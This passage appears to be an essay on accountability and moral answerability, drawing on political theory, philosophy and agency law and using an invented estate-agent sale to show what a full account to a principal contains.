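# Accountability as Answerability: What an Agent Must Be Able to Explain, and to Whom

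## What does it mean to be accountable to someone?

Accountability is a relationship between someone who acts and someone entitled to an explanation of the action. The actor must say what they did and why, and the other may question and judge the explanation. Political scientists, lawyers and philosophers use the idea mostly where one person or body has power to act on behalf of another, as ministers do for a parliament, directors for shareholders and solicitors for their clients. In everyday political talk, the word is used much more loosely and often means little more than good conduct in office. Lindberg (2009) tried to recover a core meaning in *Accountability*, and counted well over a hundred types and usages in the academic literature alone.

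An owner who has moved abroad hires an estate agent to sell her old home, and authorises him to set the asking price, arrange viewings and accept an offer. The owner is the principal, the person on whose behalf someone else acts. The estate agent is her agent, a term that covers anyone who acts for a principal. Selling the house is the task. Two months later he accepts £380,000, although another bidder had offered £395,000, and the owner rings to ask why. He explains that the higher bidder still had to sell his own flat and had already pulled out of one purchase, whereas the lower bidder had the cash ready. That answer is an account, which is a statement of both what the agent did and why, given to someone entitled to it.

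The owner may still think the agent chose badly, but he owed her the explanation and would have owed it even if the sale had gone perfectly. In *Accountability*, Waldron (2014) traces this duty to the business being hers. Her property changes hands, and she may have to take responsibility for what the agent does in her name. On this view, a principal doesn't need to suspect fraud or incompetence before she asks for an explanation.

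Such arrangements are old. A thirteenth-century English treatise on running estates, reproduced in the Medieval Sourcebook, required a lord's steward to answer for his actions and orders when each manor's accounts were reviewed. Lane (2023) explains in *Plato and the Idea of Political Office* that every official in Athens in the fourth century BCE faced an audit at the end of his term. The audit covered the public money he had spent and any complaint a citizen brought. Until he passed it, he could not lawfully travel or transfer his property.

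### Five conditions and a sequence

Underneath the hundred usages Lindberg found broad agreement on a small core, which he set out as five conditions:

1. There is an agent who is to give an account.
2. There is a domain, meaning the area or set of responsibilities that the account covers.
3. There is a principal to whom the agent is to give it.
4. The principal has the right to require the agent to inform, and to explain or justify decisions, within that domain.
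5. The principal has the right to sanction the agent, that is, to impose a penalty or other adverse consequence, if the agent fails to do so.

Lindberg treats a relationship that lacks any of the five as something other than accountability, not as a weaker form of it.

The second condition limits the duty, so the estate agent need not tell the owner how he votes or what he charges his other clients. The third and fourth exclude some people who might expect an account. The disappointed bidder lost a house through the agent's decision, but that alone does not entitle him to demand the reasons for it. Lindberg warns against assuming that the people affected by a decision are the people entitled to an account of it. None of the conditions requires a written contract or a public office, so a wholly informal relationship can qualify.

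The fifth condition is narrower than it looks. It gives the principal a right to punish silence or evasion, and says nothing about punishing a bad decision. Lindberg's illustration is the ombudsman, an official who investigates how public bodies have behaved. An ombudsman typically cannot penalise officials for what they decided, but can go to court if they refuse to supply information or to justify themselves. In the same way the owner might have a right to withhold commission until the agent explains the sale, and no right to cut it because she dislikes the price. A power over the decision itself strengthens her hand without being part of the definition. (Theorists disagree about whether accountability needs any power to punish.)

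Lindberg argues that the right to sanction a failure to account also requires a standard for telling failure from success, and evidence to apply it to. He tests this on political patronage, where a powerful patron gives clients jobs and protection in return for loyalty. Clients may extract favours, even regularly, but they often have little or no right to ask what the patron has been doing and few means of checking the answer, so Lindberg does not count these favours as accountability. If the patron then stands for election, the clients become voters who can measure him against his campaign promises and have a recognised claim to ask about them. The relationship can then become one of accountability even if neither side becomes more generous or honest.

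Lindberg also arranged the conditions chronologically, in five steps labelled t0 to t4. At t0 the principal transfers decision-making power: the owner signs the agreement and flies home. At t1 the agent uses that power, setting a price, turning one buyer away and accepting another. At t2 the principal asks for information and justification, here by telephone. At t3 the agent either explains his decisions or fails to, for example by saying only that the market was slow. At t4 the principal sanctions him or takes no action. Because t1 requires that the agent had something to decide, Lindberg excludes puppets, whose every act is determined by someone else.

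Because the fourth condition is a right to ask, the agent is accountable from t0 onwards, even if the principal never asks. The order of steps is a simplification, though. Waldron points out that agents often report at intervals while the task is still running, in which case the middle steps repeat, and an unsatisfactory answer in March can change what the agent has authority to do in April.

### When the questioner is not the principal

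The owner of the house both handed over the power and asks the questions afterwards. In public life, different people often do these two jobs, and Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability in a way that allows for this. He wanted to be able to establish whether the officials and agencies of the European Union were subject to accountability at all. His definition has an actor and a forum in place of Lindberg's agent and principal. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

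A forum is any person or body entitled to question an agent and judge the answers, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. It may be the principal, but it need not be. It cannot be the world at large, because the agent must give the account to someone who can respond to it. Bovens treats transparency as a help to accountability rather than an instance of it, because a ministry can publish all its spending without any particular body being able to cross-examine it. Propaganda and general information for the public do not count as accountability for the same reason.

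If a forum takes the principal's place, accountability does not have to begin with a transfer of power, Lindberg's t0. A court can hear a negligence claim against a surgeon without ever having delegated surgery to her. Lindberg calls the ombudsman a principal, but no ombudsman transferred power to the ministries under investigation, so his own example meets his five conditions without fitting his timeline. Bovens's terms suit this case better because "principal" keeps its ordinary sense of someone who delegates, while "forum" names the role of asking and judging.

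Where there was no delegation, the duty to answer must come from somewhere else. According to Bovens, the duty to answer to courts and professional disciplinary committees comes from laws and regulations that give them formal authority to compel an answer. Most auditors and ombudsmen have few such powers, but the agencies they inspect know that they report to a minister or a parliament. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. Some public agencies explain themselves to interest groups or citizens because they feel morally obliged to, even though no superior forces them to. Bovens leaves open how many of these arrangements count as accountability, since these groups and citizens often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences.

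An agent who answers to more forums also faces more questions about the same act, and can still have a good deal to explain after satisfying the principal completely. Suppose the estate agent had kept quiet about damp in the cellar and got the full £395,000 that way. An owner who cared only about price might be delighted. A court hearing the buyer's claim would ask whether the agent had misled the buyer, and a professional association would ask whether the agent had followed its code. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes: forums want different information, apply different criteria, and are likely to reach different verdicts.

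The same person can also be a forum in one relationship and an actor in another. In a parliamentary democracy, civil servants answer to a minister, the minister answers to parliament, and members of parliament answer to voters at elections, so ministers and members of parliament hold both roles.

Bovens agrees with Lindberg that the account comes after the act, and he uses this to distinguish accountability from consultation, where people give their views before a decision. He admits that the two are hard to separate in practice. A minister may have to justify a negotiating position to a parliamentary committee before leaving for Brussels, and may have to change it if the committee is unconvinced. Officials also adjust their plans in advance when they expect hard questions, which is much of the reason for asking them.

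### Whose business, and whose standard

Waldron divides the subject differently, by what gives the questioner standing. Agent-accountability is the duty an agent owes a principal, who may demand an account of the work done in her name and, if she sees fit, sanction or replace the agent or end the arrangement. Forensic accountability is a person's liability to have a tribunal, or something like one, assess their actions against an established norm. "Forensic" here has its older sense of belonging to the courts.

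In agent-accountability, the agent is always accountable to someone. A defendant stands before a judge, but he was not acting on the judge's behalf, and Waldron says his real accountability is to the law. The judge must also apply an existing norm, whereas the owner of the house can decide what to judge the sale by when she hears the account. She might care about the price, the speed, or whether the buyers mean to keep the old pear trees. If she could judge only by instructions she had given beforehand, Waldron thinks, the relationship would already be moving towards forensic accountability.

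The principal's freedom to choose criteria afterwards conflicts with Lindberg's demand for standards less than it seems to, because the agent's answer and the agent's performance can be judged separately. The owner needs some idea of what counts as a proper answer, or she could never say that the agent had failed to give one, but she does not need to have announced how she would rate the sale. Lindberg's wording allows for this, since he asks for standards of information and justification, and only "perhaps" for standards of performance.

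Either kind of accountability can exist without the other. An owner may dismiss an estate agent for taking too long over the viewings, even though he broke no law or term of his contract. He is accountable to her as her agent, but no tribunal would hear the matter. For the reverse case, Waldron imagines a king who regards the realm as his private inheritance. His sheriffs are his agents and owe him an account of how they treat the people. The king acts on nobody's behalf, so his subjects are not his principals and cannot call him to account as their agent, though a tribunal might still try him for offences against them. Both kinds of accountability can also apply to the same act. If the estate agent pockets the deposit, the owner can demand an explanation because he was handling her sale, and a court can try him because theft is a crime.

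The king's case also shows that someone can be supposed to look after other people's interests without being accountable to them. A king may swear at his coronation to care for his people and still owe them no account. Waldron makes the same point about trusts, in which one person, the settlor, puts property in a trustee's hands for someone else's benefit. As he describes the law, a beneficiary who wants an account from the trustee must go through a court, under fairly rigid conditions and on the settlor's terms. Renaissance Venice was similar. Everyone accepted that officials were conducting public business, and the senate scrutinised them, but ordinary members of the public had no active right to demand an account.

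Democracies claim to have put the people in the owner's position. The Massachusetts Constitution of 1780, which Carpenter (2025) quotes in *Toward a Theory of Office*, describes magistrates and officers as the people's "substitutes and agents", who are "at all times accountable to them". One obvious difficulty is that the people, as principal, disagree among themselves. Waldron replies that he and his wife may also disagree when they hire an agent to buy a house, both about what they want and about how well the agent is doing. They need a procedure for settling this, and elections serve that purpose, among others, for a country. In the meantime, each of them can still ask the agent what he has been doing. Waldron holds that citizens, singly or in groups, can likewise ask their government for an account, and that it may not refuse by saying that it owes one only to "the people" as a whole.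 The legal scholar Edward Rubin, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell in 2015, wrote that an elected representative therefore has a duty to explain himself even to constituents who voted for someone else.

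## Is being answerable the same as being open to blame or punishment?

A constituent can ask her representative to explain himself, but she may have no way to punish him until the next election, and none at all if he is about to retire. Political theorists disagree about whether he is still accountable to her. Some define accountability to include the power to punish, while others think he has a duty to explain himself even if she can't punish him.

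### Explanations and penalties

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) defines A as accountable to B if there is an understanding that A must act in some way on B's behalf, and B has the power, under formal or informal rules, to sanction or reward A for how A does it. In a footnote that Waldron quotes, Fearon objects that talk of accountability without sanctions "blurs accountability with moral responsibility" and departs from ordinary usage. Robert Behn makes the same point about usage in *Rethinking Democratic Accountability* (2001), which Waldron also quotes. Behn complains that dictionaries, which define accountability as a duty to answer, explain and justify, lag behind everyday speech, in which people who want to hold someone accountable are "usually planning some kind of punishment".

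Behn is right about how people talk after a scandal, but the members of a tennis club also expect the treasurer to account for the subscriptions every year, even though nobody plans to punish her. The problem with Fearon's definition is that neither condition involves an explanation. Fruit pickers paid by the kilo work on the farmer's behalf, and he can reward or penalise each of them for their performance without asking a question, so by this definition they are accountable to him. The definition suits Fearon's inquiry into how far incentives such as elections lead an agent to do what the principal would want, but it is a poor guide to when someone owes an explanation.

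Waldron holds that an agent must explain himself to the principal because the business is hers, so he may not reply that he need do so only when she is thinking of dismissing him. Waldron cites Mark Philp's *Political Conduct* (2007) in agreement. In *Delimiting Democratic Accountability* (2009), Philp argued that theorists frequently distort the concept of accountability by making it serve their models and principles, and the example of the fruit pickers suggests how that can happen.

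Fearon could accept that the estate agent owes an explanation even to a delighted owner, since she still has the power to withhold commission or recommend him to friends. To refute Fearon, Waldron needs a case in which the principal has no such power. Such a case is awkward for him because his own definition pairs the agent's duty to explain with the principal's power to sanction or replace the agent. His argument shows that an agent owes an account even when no penalty is expected, but not that accountability can exist where no penalty was ever possible.

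Suppose the estate agent has collected his commission and retired, and the owner has no court or professional body left to turn to. She rings to ask why he turned down £395,000. By Waldron's reasoning, he still owes her an answer because it was her house. Fearon would call this only a moral responsibility, and Lindberg wouldn't call it accountability either. Lindberg criticises the political scientists Smulovitz and Peruzzotti for describing a "societal accountability" that includes no right to sanction. Without that right, he argues, decision-makers explain only as much as they are comfortable explaining, and so choose how far they are held to account.

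Lindberg's definition, however, requires the questioner to have far less power than Fearon's does. He counts the ombudsman, who can act against a refusal to explain but not against the decision. He also counts an elected politician who can require a civil servant to justify a decision but may not demote or dismiss him for it if he followed the rules and his instructions. Neither relationship clearly qualifies under Fearon's definition, because neither questioner can punish poor performance as such. Lindberg's definition excludes the fruit pickers unless the farmer has a right to make them explain themselves.

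This seems the better place to draw the line when comparing real institutions. An absolute ruler may morally owe his people an explanation, but a political scientist who called him accountable for that reason would fail to distinguish him from a prime minister whom parliament can compel to answer. Still, a right to punish refusal only makes sense if the agent already owed the explanation. The retired estate agent who puts the phone down has wronged the owner, although she can do nothing about it. Waldron explains why he owed her an answer, and Lindberg's fifth condition concerns whether anyone could have made him give it. Neither implies that an agent who must explain a decision deserves punishment for making it.

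### Answering for attitudes

Moral philosophers use "answerability" for a relation that can exist without a contract, office or principal. In *Varieties of answerability*, Kiener (2023) describes the shared idea that it can be fitting or even obligatory for a person to explain, justify or excuse her conduct because of how that conduct is connected to her moral agency, not because explaining would do some good. Philosophers disagree about what the connection is.

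Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, ties moral responsibility to a person's judgments about reasons. On her account, being morally responsible for something means being open in principle to a demand to justify it. We can sensibly ask a man to justify a lie, his contempt for a colleague, or his failure to notice a friend's distress, because these all reflect what he takes to matter, even if he made those judgments hastily or unconsciously. His height and heartbeat don't reflect such judgments, so "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for a cause.

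Smith adds "in principle" because there may be nobody in a position to demand a justification. The disappointed bidder for the house has no right to hear the estate agent's reasons, but the agent's choice is still the kind of thing a person has reasons for, so he is answerable for it in Smith's sense. Her definition covers what someone could sensibly ask a person to justify but not who may ask, which political theorists treat as half the subject.

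A person can be answerable in this sense without being at fault. A man who gives half his salary to charity is as answerable for that as he would be for stealing the same sum, but whether anyone may criticise him depends on whether he has violated a moral norm. But Smith argues that blaming someone always involves, at least implicitly, demanding that they justify themselves, so people can be to blame only for things they are answerable for.

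Smith was replying to Shoemaker (2011), whose article has the same main title as hers. Shoemaker had argued that a complete theory needs three concepts of responsibility:

- Attributability concerns whether an attitude or action expresses who someone is, and it supports judgments of character such as "cruel" or "generous".
- Answerability concerns the reasons a person took to justify what she did.
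- Accountability, a narrower notion here than in political theory, is being open to sanctions for flouting the basic demands of a relationship. The sanction may be no more than an expression of resentment.

In a later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, he matched the three to a person's character, judgment and regard for others. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this lets him say that someone can be responsible in one way but not in another.

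Shoemaker separates attributability from answerability by pointing to attitudes that people hold for no reason. One example is a serial killer's mother who judges her son to be worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Another is a woman who still cares about a former partner who treated her horribly. Shoemaker argues that a demand for justification is an attempt to communicate, so it has a point only if the person addressed can respond with reasons. These women have none to give, so he concludes that they are not answerable for caring. But their caring expresses who they are, so they are responsible for it in the attributability sense. Shoemaker says something similar about a man who fears spiders but sincerely believes they are harmless. People criticise the man for being irrational, but he has no reasons for being irrational to offer them.

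Smith answers that the man is responsible for both his fear and his belief, and that his irrationality is nothing more than these two together. She also doubts that the mother cares about her son for no reason. A woman who had given the boy up for adoption at birth would probably not feel this way, which suggests that the history he shares with the mother who raised him serves as a reason for her. Smith admits that she cannot prove this and that examples will not settle the matter.

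Smith puts more weight on a different objection, that attributability covers too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder shapes a person's motives and relationships as deeply as any love does, yet few people would hold someone responsible for having it. If someone calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital, and then learns that Joe has a severe case of the disorder, the critic takes the word back. Smith infers that even judgments of character presuppose answerability. She acknowledges in a footnote that her own theory faces a similar difficulty, because a person who is terrified of contamination does seem to be misjudging the danger. She only sketches a reply, that the required connection to judgment fails in such disorders, so the example remains a problem for both theories until someone develops that reply.

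Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, defends Smith's side with a different argument. He grants that the mother has no justification to offer but argues that the question still applies to her. He draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* examined the question "Why?" in the sense that asks what good a person saw in acting. People can sometimes reject this question. A man who pumps poisoned water into a house can refuse to say why he is pumping poison if he did not know the water was poisoned, though it may still be fair to ask him to justify his ignorance. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it", however, accepts that the question applies to him but has no justification to offer.

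Shoemaker thinks of the demand as a request for information, which the thief cannot provide if he has no reasons. But people also ask "Why?" to make someone either defend what he did or disavow it. The thief cannot undo the theft, but he can concede that it was wrong. Hubbs argues that the mother, similarly, cannot stop caring about her son, but she can respond to the demand by admitting that he does not merit her care.

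One might object that the thief could have chosen not to steal, whereas the mother cannot reason herself out of love. Hubbs replies that this makes control the test of responsibility, which Smith and her allies deny. The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the mother is conceding a fault when she says "I know I shouldn't care about him" or only reporting that her feelings conflict with her judgment. Hubbs extends his argument to phobias, but Smith does not hold people responsible for genuine phobias, so the two allies would disagree about a phobic man who says he knows his fear is silly.

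Whatever the truth about the mother, Hubbs is right that being answerable differs from having an answer. An estate agent who chose the lower bidder and could say only "I just preferred him" would still be answerable to the owner. Hubbs also distinguishes asking why from blaming. Blaming is a kind of judgment, and someone who asks "Why?" has not yet made that judgment, even if he hopes to find grounds for it.

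Shoemaker illustrates the other boundary, between answerability and accountability, with a married couple. Every anniversary George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, despite her increasingly obvious hints, until she gives up hinting. In a second version, she finds proof that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks Martha holds George answerable when she is disappointed about the flowers, but accountable when she is furious about the affairs. Smith thinks George bears the same kind of responsibility in both cases, for a small failing in the first and a grave one in the second. If the first Martha finally lost her temper over the carnations, it would be odd for her outburst to change the kind of responsibility George bears, since he would have done nothing new.

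This works against Shoemaker if accountability depends on whether Martha imposes a sanction. But Smith notes that he also defines accountability by the kind of demand George has broken, and on that definition an outburst over flowers doesn't affect whether George is accountable. Shoemaker can therefore keep his distinction, but it now looks like a distinction between wrongs. Smith accepts that distinction and sees no need for a second kind of responsibility to explain it. Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, traces the most basic disagreement among theorists of responsibility to the role they give to deserved harm, and that diagnosis fits this dispute. Smith allows that if being responsible meant being fit for eternal damnation, the conditions for it would have to be much stricter.

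### Having to answer and having a good answer

In *Answering for Crime*, Duff (2007) separates responsibility from liability within criminal law. He understands responsibility as answerability to those with the standing to call one to account, and liability as exposure to blame or, in a criminal court, to conviction. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, Duff (2009) illustrates the difference with a man who tells you that he drove into your parked car and badly dented it. You would probably not blame him straight away, but you would expect him to explain, and you could criticise him if he shrugged and walked off.

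A man asked why he damaged your car may be able to justify what he did, because he swerved to avoid a small boy who had run into the road. Or he may have an excuse, because the steering failed in a car he had maintained carefully. In both cases he accepts that he damaged your car and gives you a reason not to blame him. His answer may also be true but inadequate. Perhaps he swerved to avoid a snail, or the steering failed because he never had it checked. He has nothing to answer for only if he can deny responsibility altogether, say because someone else was driving or because an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel.

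In Duff's terms, answerability creates a presumption of liability, and a good answer defeats it. Responsibility and blame are therefore successive stages of one process, and someone can be responsible without being open to blame. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter building on the philosopher Gary Watson's work, disagrees with Shoemaker and argues that answerability works analogously in morality and law. It also argues that anyone who calls a person to answer must be ready to listen. By that standard, a judge who has decided the verdict before the defendant speaks is not holding him answerable.

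English criminal law puts the boundary between the stages in different places for different offences. Normally the prosecution must prove both that the accused did the prohibited thing and that he had a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Until it has done so, he has nothing to answer for in court. Under the Drugs (Prevention of Misuse) Act 1964, a man who reasonably believed that his packet held baking powder was guilty if it held a prohibited drug. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which replaced that law, the prosecution still had to prove only possession, but the accused could avoid conviction by proving that he neither knew nor suspected, nor had reason to suspect, what he had. Duff calls the 1964 rule strict liability and the 1971 rule strict answerability.

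| Rule | What the prosecution must prove | What can still save the accused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offence, such as wounding | The act, and intention or recklessness | A defence such as self-defence or duress |
| Strict answerability (1971 Act) | Possession of the drug | Proof that he had no reason to suspect what it was |
| Strict liability (1964 Act) | Possession of the drug | Innocent ignorance does not help |

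Many lawyers dislike strict answerability because it seems to make innocent people prove their innocence. Duff points out that a defendant who pleads self-defence must already produce some evidence for it. He adds that moral answerability is typically strict too. If a running child pushes me into your vase, or I take your umbrella reasonably believing it is mine, you will rightly expect me to explain.

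The vase example shows that people accept strict answerability in daily life without thinking it unjust, but it gives weaker support to the criminal rule. A guest who cannot explain the vase loses some goodwill, while a defendant who cannot prove his ignorance may go to prison. The burdens of proof also differ. Once a defendant produces evidence of self-defence, the prosecution must disprove it, but under the 1971 Act the defendant must prove his ignorance himself. In *O Call Me Not to Justify the Wrong*, Duarte d'Almeida disputes Duff's further claim that offences are the things for which a court may call someone to answer and defences are the answers. He thinks this misdescribes the law, but the dented car example does not depend on Duff's claim.

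### The blameless lorry driver

Kiener credits Duff with the idea that moral answerability can be strict, meaning that it requires no fault. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024) he turns the idea into a general principle, which he then applies to harm caused by AI systems. A person is morally answerable for a harm, he proposes, if two clauses are true of her:

1. She caused the harm (the causation clause).
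2. She already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type (the obligation clause).

The two clauses are jointly sufficient, but Kiener does not claim they are necessary. Someone can satisfy both clauses even if she has done everything the obligation required.

Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe "agent-regret", the particular sorrow of someone who wishes his own actions had not led to the harm. Kiener uses it to ask what the driver owes. The driver caused the death, and all drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, so both clauses of the principle apply. Without the obligation clause, the principle could also apply to a friend who had invited the child over that afternoon, if the invitation counts as part of the cause.

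The child's family may therefore ask the driver to explain himself, and he must do so. He should tell them what happened as he saw it, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. If everyone knows that he was not at fault, a sentence or two may be enough. Kiener thinks the family are still owed this explanation even if they already know every fact, because they are entitled to hear it from the driver.

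To support the principle, he borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. Suppose a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't, perhaps for an even better reason. Gardner holds that the father's original reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow, making it up to them otherwise, or at least apologising. The lorry driver met every reasonable expectation, so in one sense he complied fully with his obligation, but in another he fell short because his precautions failed to prevent what they were meant to prevent.

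Kiener says the driver must not treat the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. Other philosophers call such a reaction "callous" and "appalling". It would disrespect the family and so injure them a second time. If he answers their questions, he recognises that they have a claim on him and avoids that further injury. Answering is therefore at least part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do, but says the argument is not conclusive.

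Strict answerability resembles strict liability in that neither depends on the person's state of mind. But strict liability leads to conviction, punishment or an order to pay compensation, even if the person can show that they took proper care. The lorry driver's evidence of proper care decides whether anyone may blame him, and it is the main part of what he has to tell the family. Kiener also holds that a person either is or is not answerable, while blame comes in degrees. His *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) defends the notion against the charge that it is a contradiction in terms, and his *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025) draws on reverse burdens of proof in criminal law, the device used in the 1971 Act.

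Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable for the child's death, because the death does not reflect the driver's judgment. As Kiener reports Shoemaker's view, a harm reflects a person's judgment only if the person still endorses his reason for acting despite the harm, or if it makes sense for him to go back over his decisions and change something for next time. The driver endorses no reason for hitting a child, and he made no mistake that he could correct.

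This disagreement comes partly from what the driver is supposed to answer for. His speed, his attention to the road and his choice of route all reflect his judgment, so Shoemaker and Smith can agree that the parents may ask about those. The parents cannot sensibly ask him to justify the death, since he saw no good in it. Kiener, like Smith, defines answering as giving one's justifying reasons for thinking, feeling or acting as one did. That definition fits the driving better than the death. To cover the death, Kiener has to count an acknowledgement or an apology as an answer, which stretches the word's meaning.

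People at the roadside question the driver because they do not yet know whether he was at fault. This might seem to favour Kiener, but Shoemaker can reply that it may be right to question someone who is not responsible, as when the police question a man who turns out to have been in another town. The two views differ most clearly over the family, who already know everything. If the driver still owes them an answer, the reason cannot be that they need to find out what happened.

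Gardner's principle may supply that reason, but only if the driver had reason to keep the child alive as well as to take care. He did take care, so only the reason to keep the child alive could have gone unmet, through nobody's fault, and now call for a next best thing. He plausibly had that reason, because people value careful driving for the lives it saves. Even so, this does not establish that he is responsible for the death, since his duty to speak to the parents might be a new one that the accident created. Kiener says that it makes no difference to him whether the duty is new or old, but it matters to his dispute with Shoemaker. If the duty is new, Shoemaker could agree that the driver must face the parents and still deny that he is morally responsible for what happened.

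Kiener is thus more convincing about what the driver owes the family than about whether to call it moral responsibility. The first point is enough to separate owing an explanation from being open to blame, since the parents may have a right to hear from a man they have no grounds to reproach. The estate agent can be in a similar position. If his cash buyer dies the day before completion, he has done nothing wrong but still has to ring the owner and explain. He owes her that call because he was handling her sale, even though, unlike the driver, he caused no harm.

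## What must an agent be able to tell its principal?

An estate agent whose buyer has died can tell the owner everything that matters in a minute. A sale that went through takes longer to explain, because the agent made choices along the way that the owner did not see. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, consider what a software agent would have to record in order to explain itself later, and their answer suits human agents as well. It should keep a record of the circumstances at each point of decision, the options it considered, the option it took and why, and the results. Someone working under instructions must also say where he departed from them, and an honest agent will admit what he still does not know. An adequate account therefore has six parts:

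1. What the agent did, and what came of it.
2. What he knew at the time.
3. Which options were open to him.
4. Why he chose as he did.
5. Where he departed from his instructions.
6. What remains uncertain.

The third part covers the options that were open to the agent, including any he did not consider, because the principal may most want to hear about one the agent overlooked.

### One sale, three accounts

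In an invented example, Helen lives in Lisbon and wants to sell a terraced house she inherited in England. She tells Paul, an estate agent, to accept nothing below £300,000 and to advertise for at least four weeks. She needs the money by 30 June, when she must pay for a flat or lose her £15,000 deposit. According to a summary of *Thuman v Best* (1907) by isurv, an information service for surveyors, the judge said estate agents have no general authority to make contracts for their clients. Helen therefore gives Paul written authority to accept an offer and sign for her.

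In the third week Ms Reed offers £325,000, on condition that she can get a mortgage. Two days later Mr Okafor offers £310,000 in cash, and Paul accepts. Helen writes to ask how he arrived at that price. He might reply:

> The house sold for £310,000, which is £10,000 more than the minimum you set. You will have the money well before 30 June.

This is a bad account, although every word of it is true. Paul reports only the result, so Helen cannot learn from his reply that anyone offered more and has no reason to ask. He also encourages her to compare the price with a figure she chose before anyone had made an offer.

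He could tell her a little more:

> I had two offers, £310,000 in cash and £325,000 from a buyer who needed a mortgage. I took the cash because mortgage sales can fall through.

Helen now knows about both offers and has a reason for the choice, but the reason is too general to test. It would have supported a cash offer of £301,000 just as well. Whether Paul was right to give up £15,000 for certainty depends on how likely Ms Reed was to get her mortgage and on what a failed sale would have cost.

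Suppose Helen would have sold later for £300,000 if the mortgage had fallen through. The higher offer would then have been worth more on average than the cash offer if its chance of success was above 40% (0.4 × £325,000 + 0.6 × £300,000 = £310,000). If she would also have lost her deposit, a failed sale would have left her with £285,000, and the break-even chance rises to 62.5%. Paul doesn't estimate the chance for her or mention the deposit. He also leaves out that he stopped advertising early and never rang her.

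A full account might read:

> On Friday 16 May I accepted £310,000 in cash from Mr Okafor and signed the contract for you. His bank had confirmed that he had the money, and he wanted an answer that day. Ms Reed had offered £325,000 on the Wednesday, but she had not yet applied for a mortgage. Your survey mentions movement in the back wall, and I thought she had about an even chance of getting a loan in time. I asked Mr Okafor for £318,000 and he refused. I could also have asked him to wait until Monday, or rung you, but I did neither. I took his offer because you stood to lose your deposit if the money came late. You had asked for four weeks of advertising, and I stopped after less than three. I should have told you about Ms Reed's offer on the Wednesday, but I assumed you would agree with me. I have since heard that a bank lent her the money for another house nearby. I don't know whether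 it would have lent on yours. I attach my notes and both offers.

Helen can check this reasoning. An even chance is better than 40% but worse than 62.5%, so on these figures Paul's choice makes sense only because her deposit was at risk. If the seller of the flat had already agreed to wait until August, she can tell Paul that he misjudged her position. The news about Ms Reed's later loan cannot count against his decision, because he did not have it at the time, but Helen may want it when she considers what the decision cost her. The letter has all six parts, but it does not give a good reason for not ringing her, because Paul had none.

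### Causes, justifications and excuses

When Helen asks why Paul took the lower offer, he could give her several kinds of answer. He could give a causal explanation of what brought the act about, perhaps that Mr Okafor was sitting in the office looking impatient and Paul's last three mortgage sales had collapsed. He could give a justification, which is a reason the act was right, for instance that cash protected her deposit. He could also give an excuse, conceding that something went wrong but explaining why she should not blame him for it. If he had gone into hospital an hour after Ms Reed made her offer, that would excuse his failure to pass it on.

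Kiener takes answering to mean giving one's justifying reasons, so he does not count a purely causal explanation as an answer. He contrasts the person who answers for an act with an eyewitness, who only gives a detached report of what happened. A trainee at the next desk could tell Helen when each offer arrived and when Paul signed, and might guess his reasons correctly, but Helen could not sensibly ask the trainee to defend the choice. If Paul wrote only that he had found himself leaning towards the cash, he would be reporting his own decision as an eyewitness would.

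Helen was in Lisbon, though, so she also needs Paul to give her the facts an eyewitness would. He has to tell her more than the sentence or two that may be enough from the blameless lorry driver. Helen has to decide whether to pay Paul, complain or use him again, and she can't do that if he only assures her that he meant well.

Causal explanations can also be useful to her. If three collapsed sales had made Paul nervous, his estimate of an even chance may have been too gloomy, even though he gave it sincerely. A cause can also support an excuse, depending on how it arose. Exhaustion might excuse a missed phone call if it came from a night at a child's bedside, but probably not if it came from a party. The reason Paul offers as a justification must be one he acted on, not one he made up afterwards.

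Helen can also learn from the kind of answer he chooses. If he justifies not ringing her, he is telling her he would do the same again, but if he offers an excuse, he accepts that she should have had the call.

An agent can justify a decision in different ways. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientists March and Olsen, who distinguish a logic of consequences from a logic of appropriateness. Paul appeals to consequences when he says the cash protected Helen's deposit. He would appeal to appropriateness if he said that £310,000 was above her minimum and that he had authority to sign. That would show he was allowed to take the cash, but Helen let him choose between acceptable offers, and she is asking why he chose the cash.

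### What an agent must say without being asked

So far Helen has had to write to Paul to learn anything, but the law of agency often requires an agent to speak first. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) sets out the US common-law rules. It is not legislation, but courts rely on it heavily. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* explains the two most relevant sections. Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts material to the agent's duties, including facts about what he did or failed to do. Section 8.12 requires him to keep accounts of the money and other property he receives or pays out for her, and to give them to her.

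DeMott illustrates the duty to provide facts with a case about Yahoo. The company's chief executive had hired a second-in-command, and a Delaware court held that she may have breached that duty by withholding information from the board about changes to his pay package. She may also have breached a separate duty to follow the board's directions about the hiring.

Much can depend on when an agent tells the principal something, as the English Court of Appeal case *Keppel v. Wheeler and Another* (1926) shows. The owner of some London flats told his estate agents to ask £6,500 and said he would consider £6,000. Within a day they found a buyer at £6,150, and the owner accepted "subject to contract", which meant that neither side was yet bound. A few days later another man offered £6,750. The agents passed this offer to the buyer instead of the owner, and the buyer resold the flats at a profit.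 The agents honestly believed that their duty to the owner had ended when he accepted the first offer.

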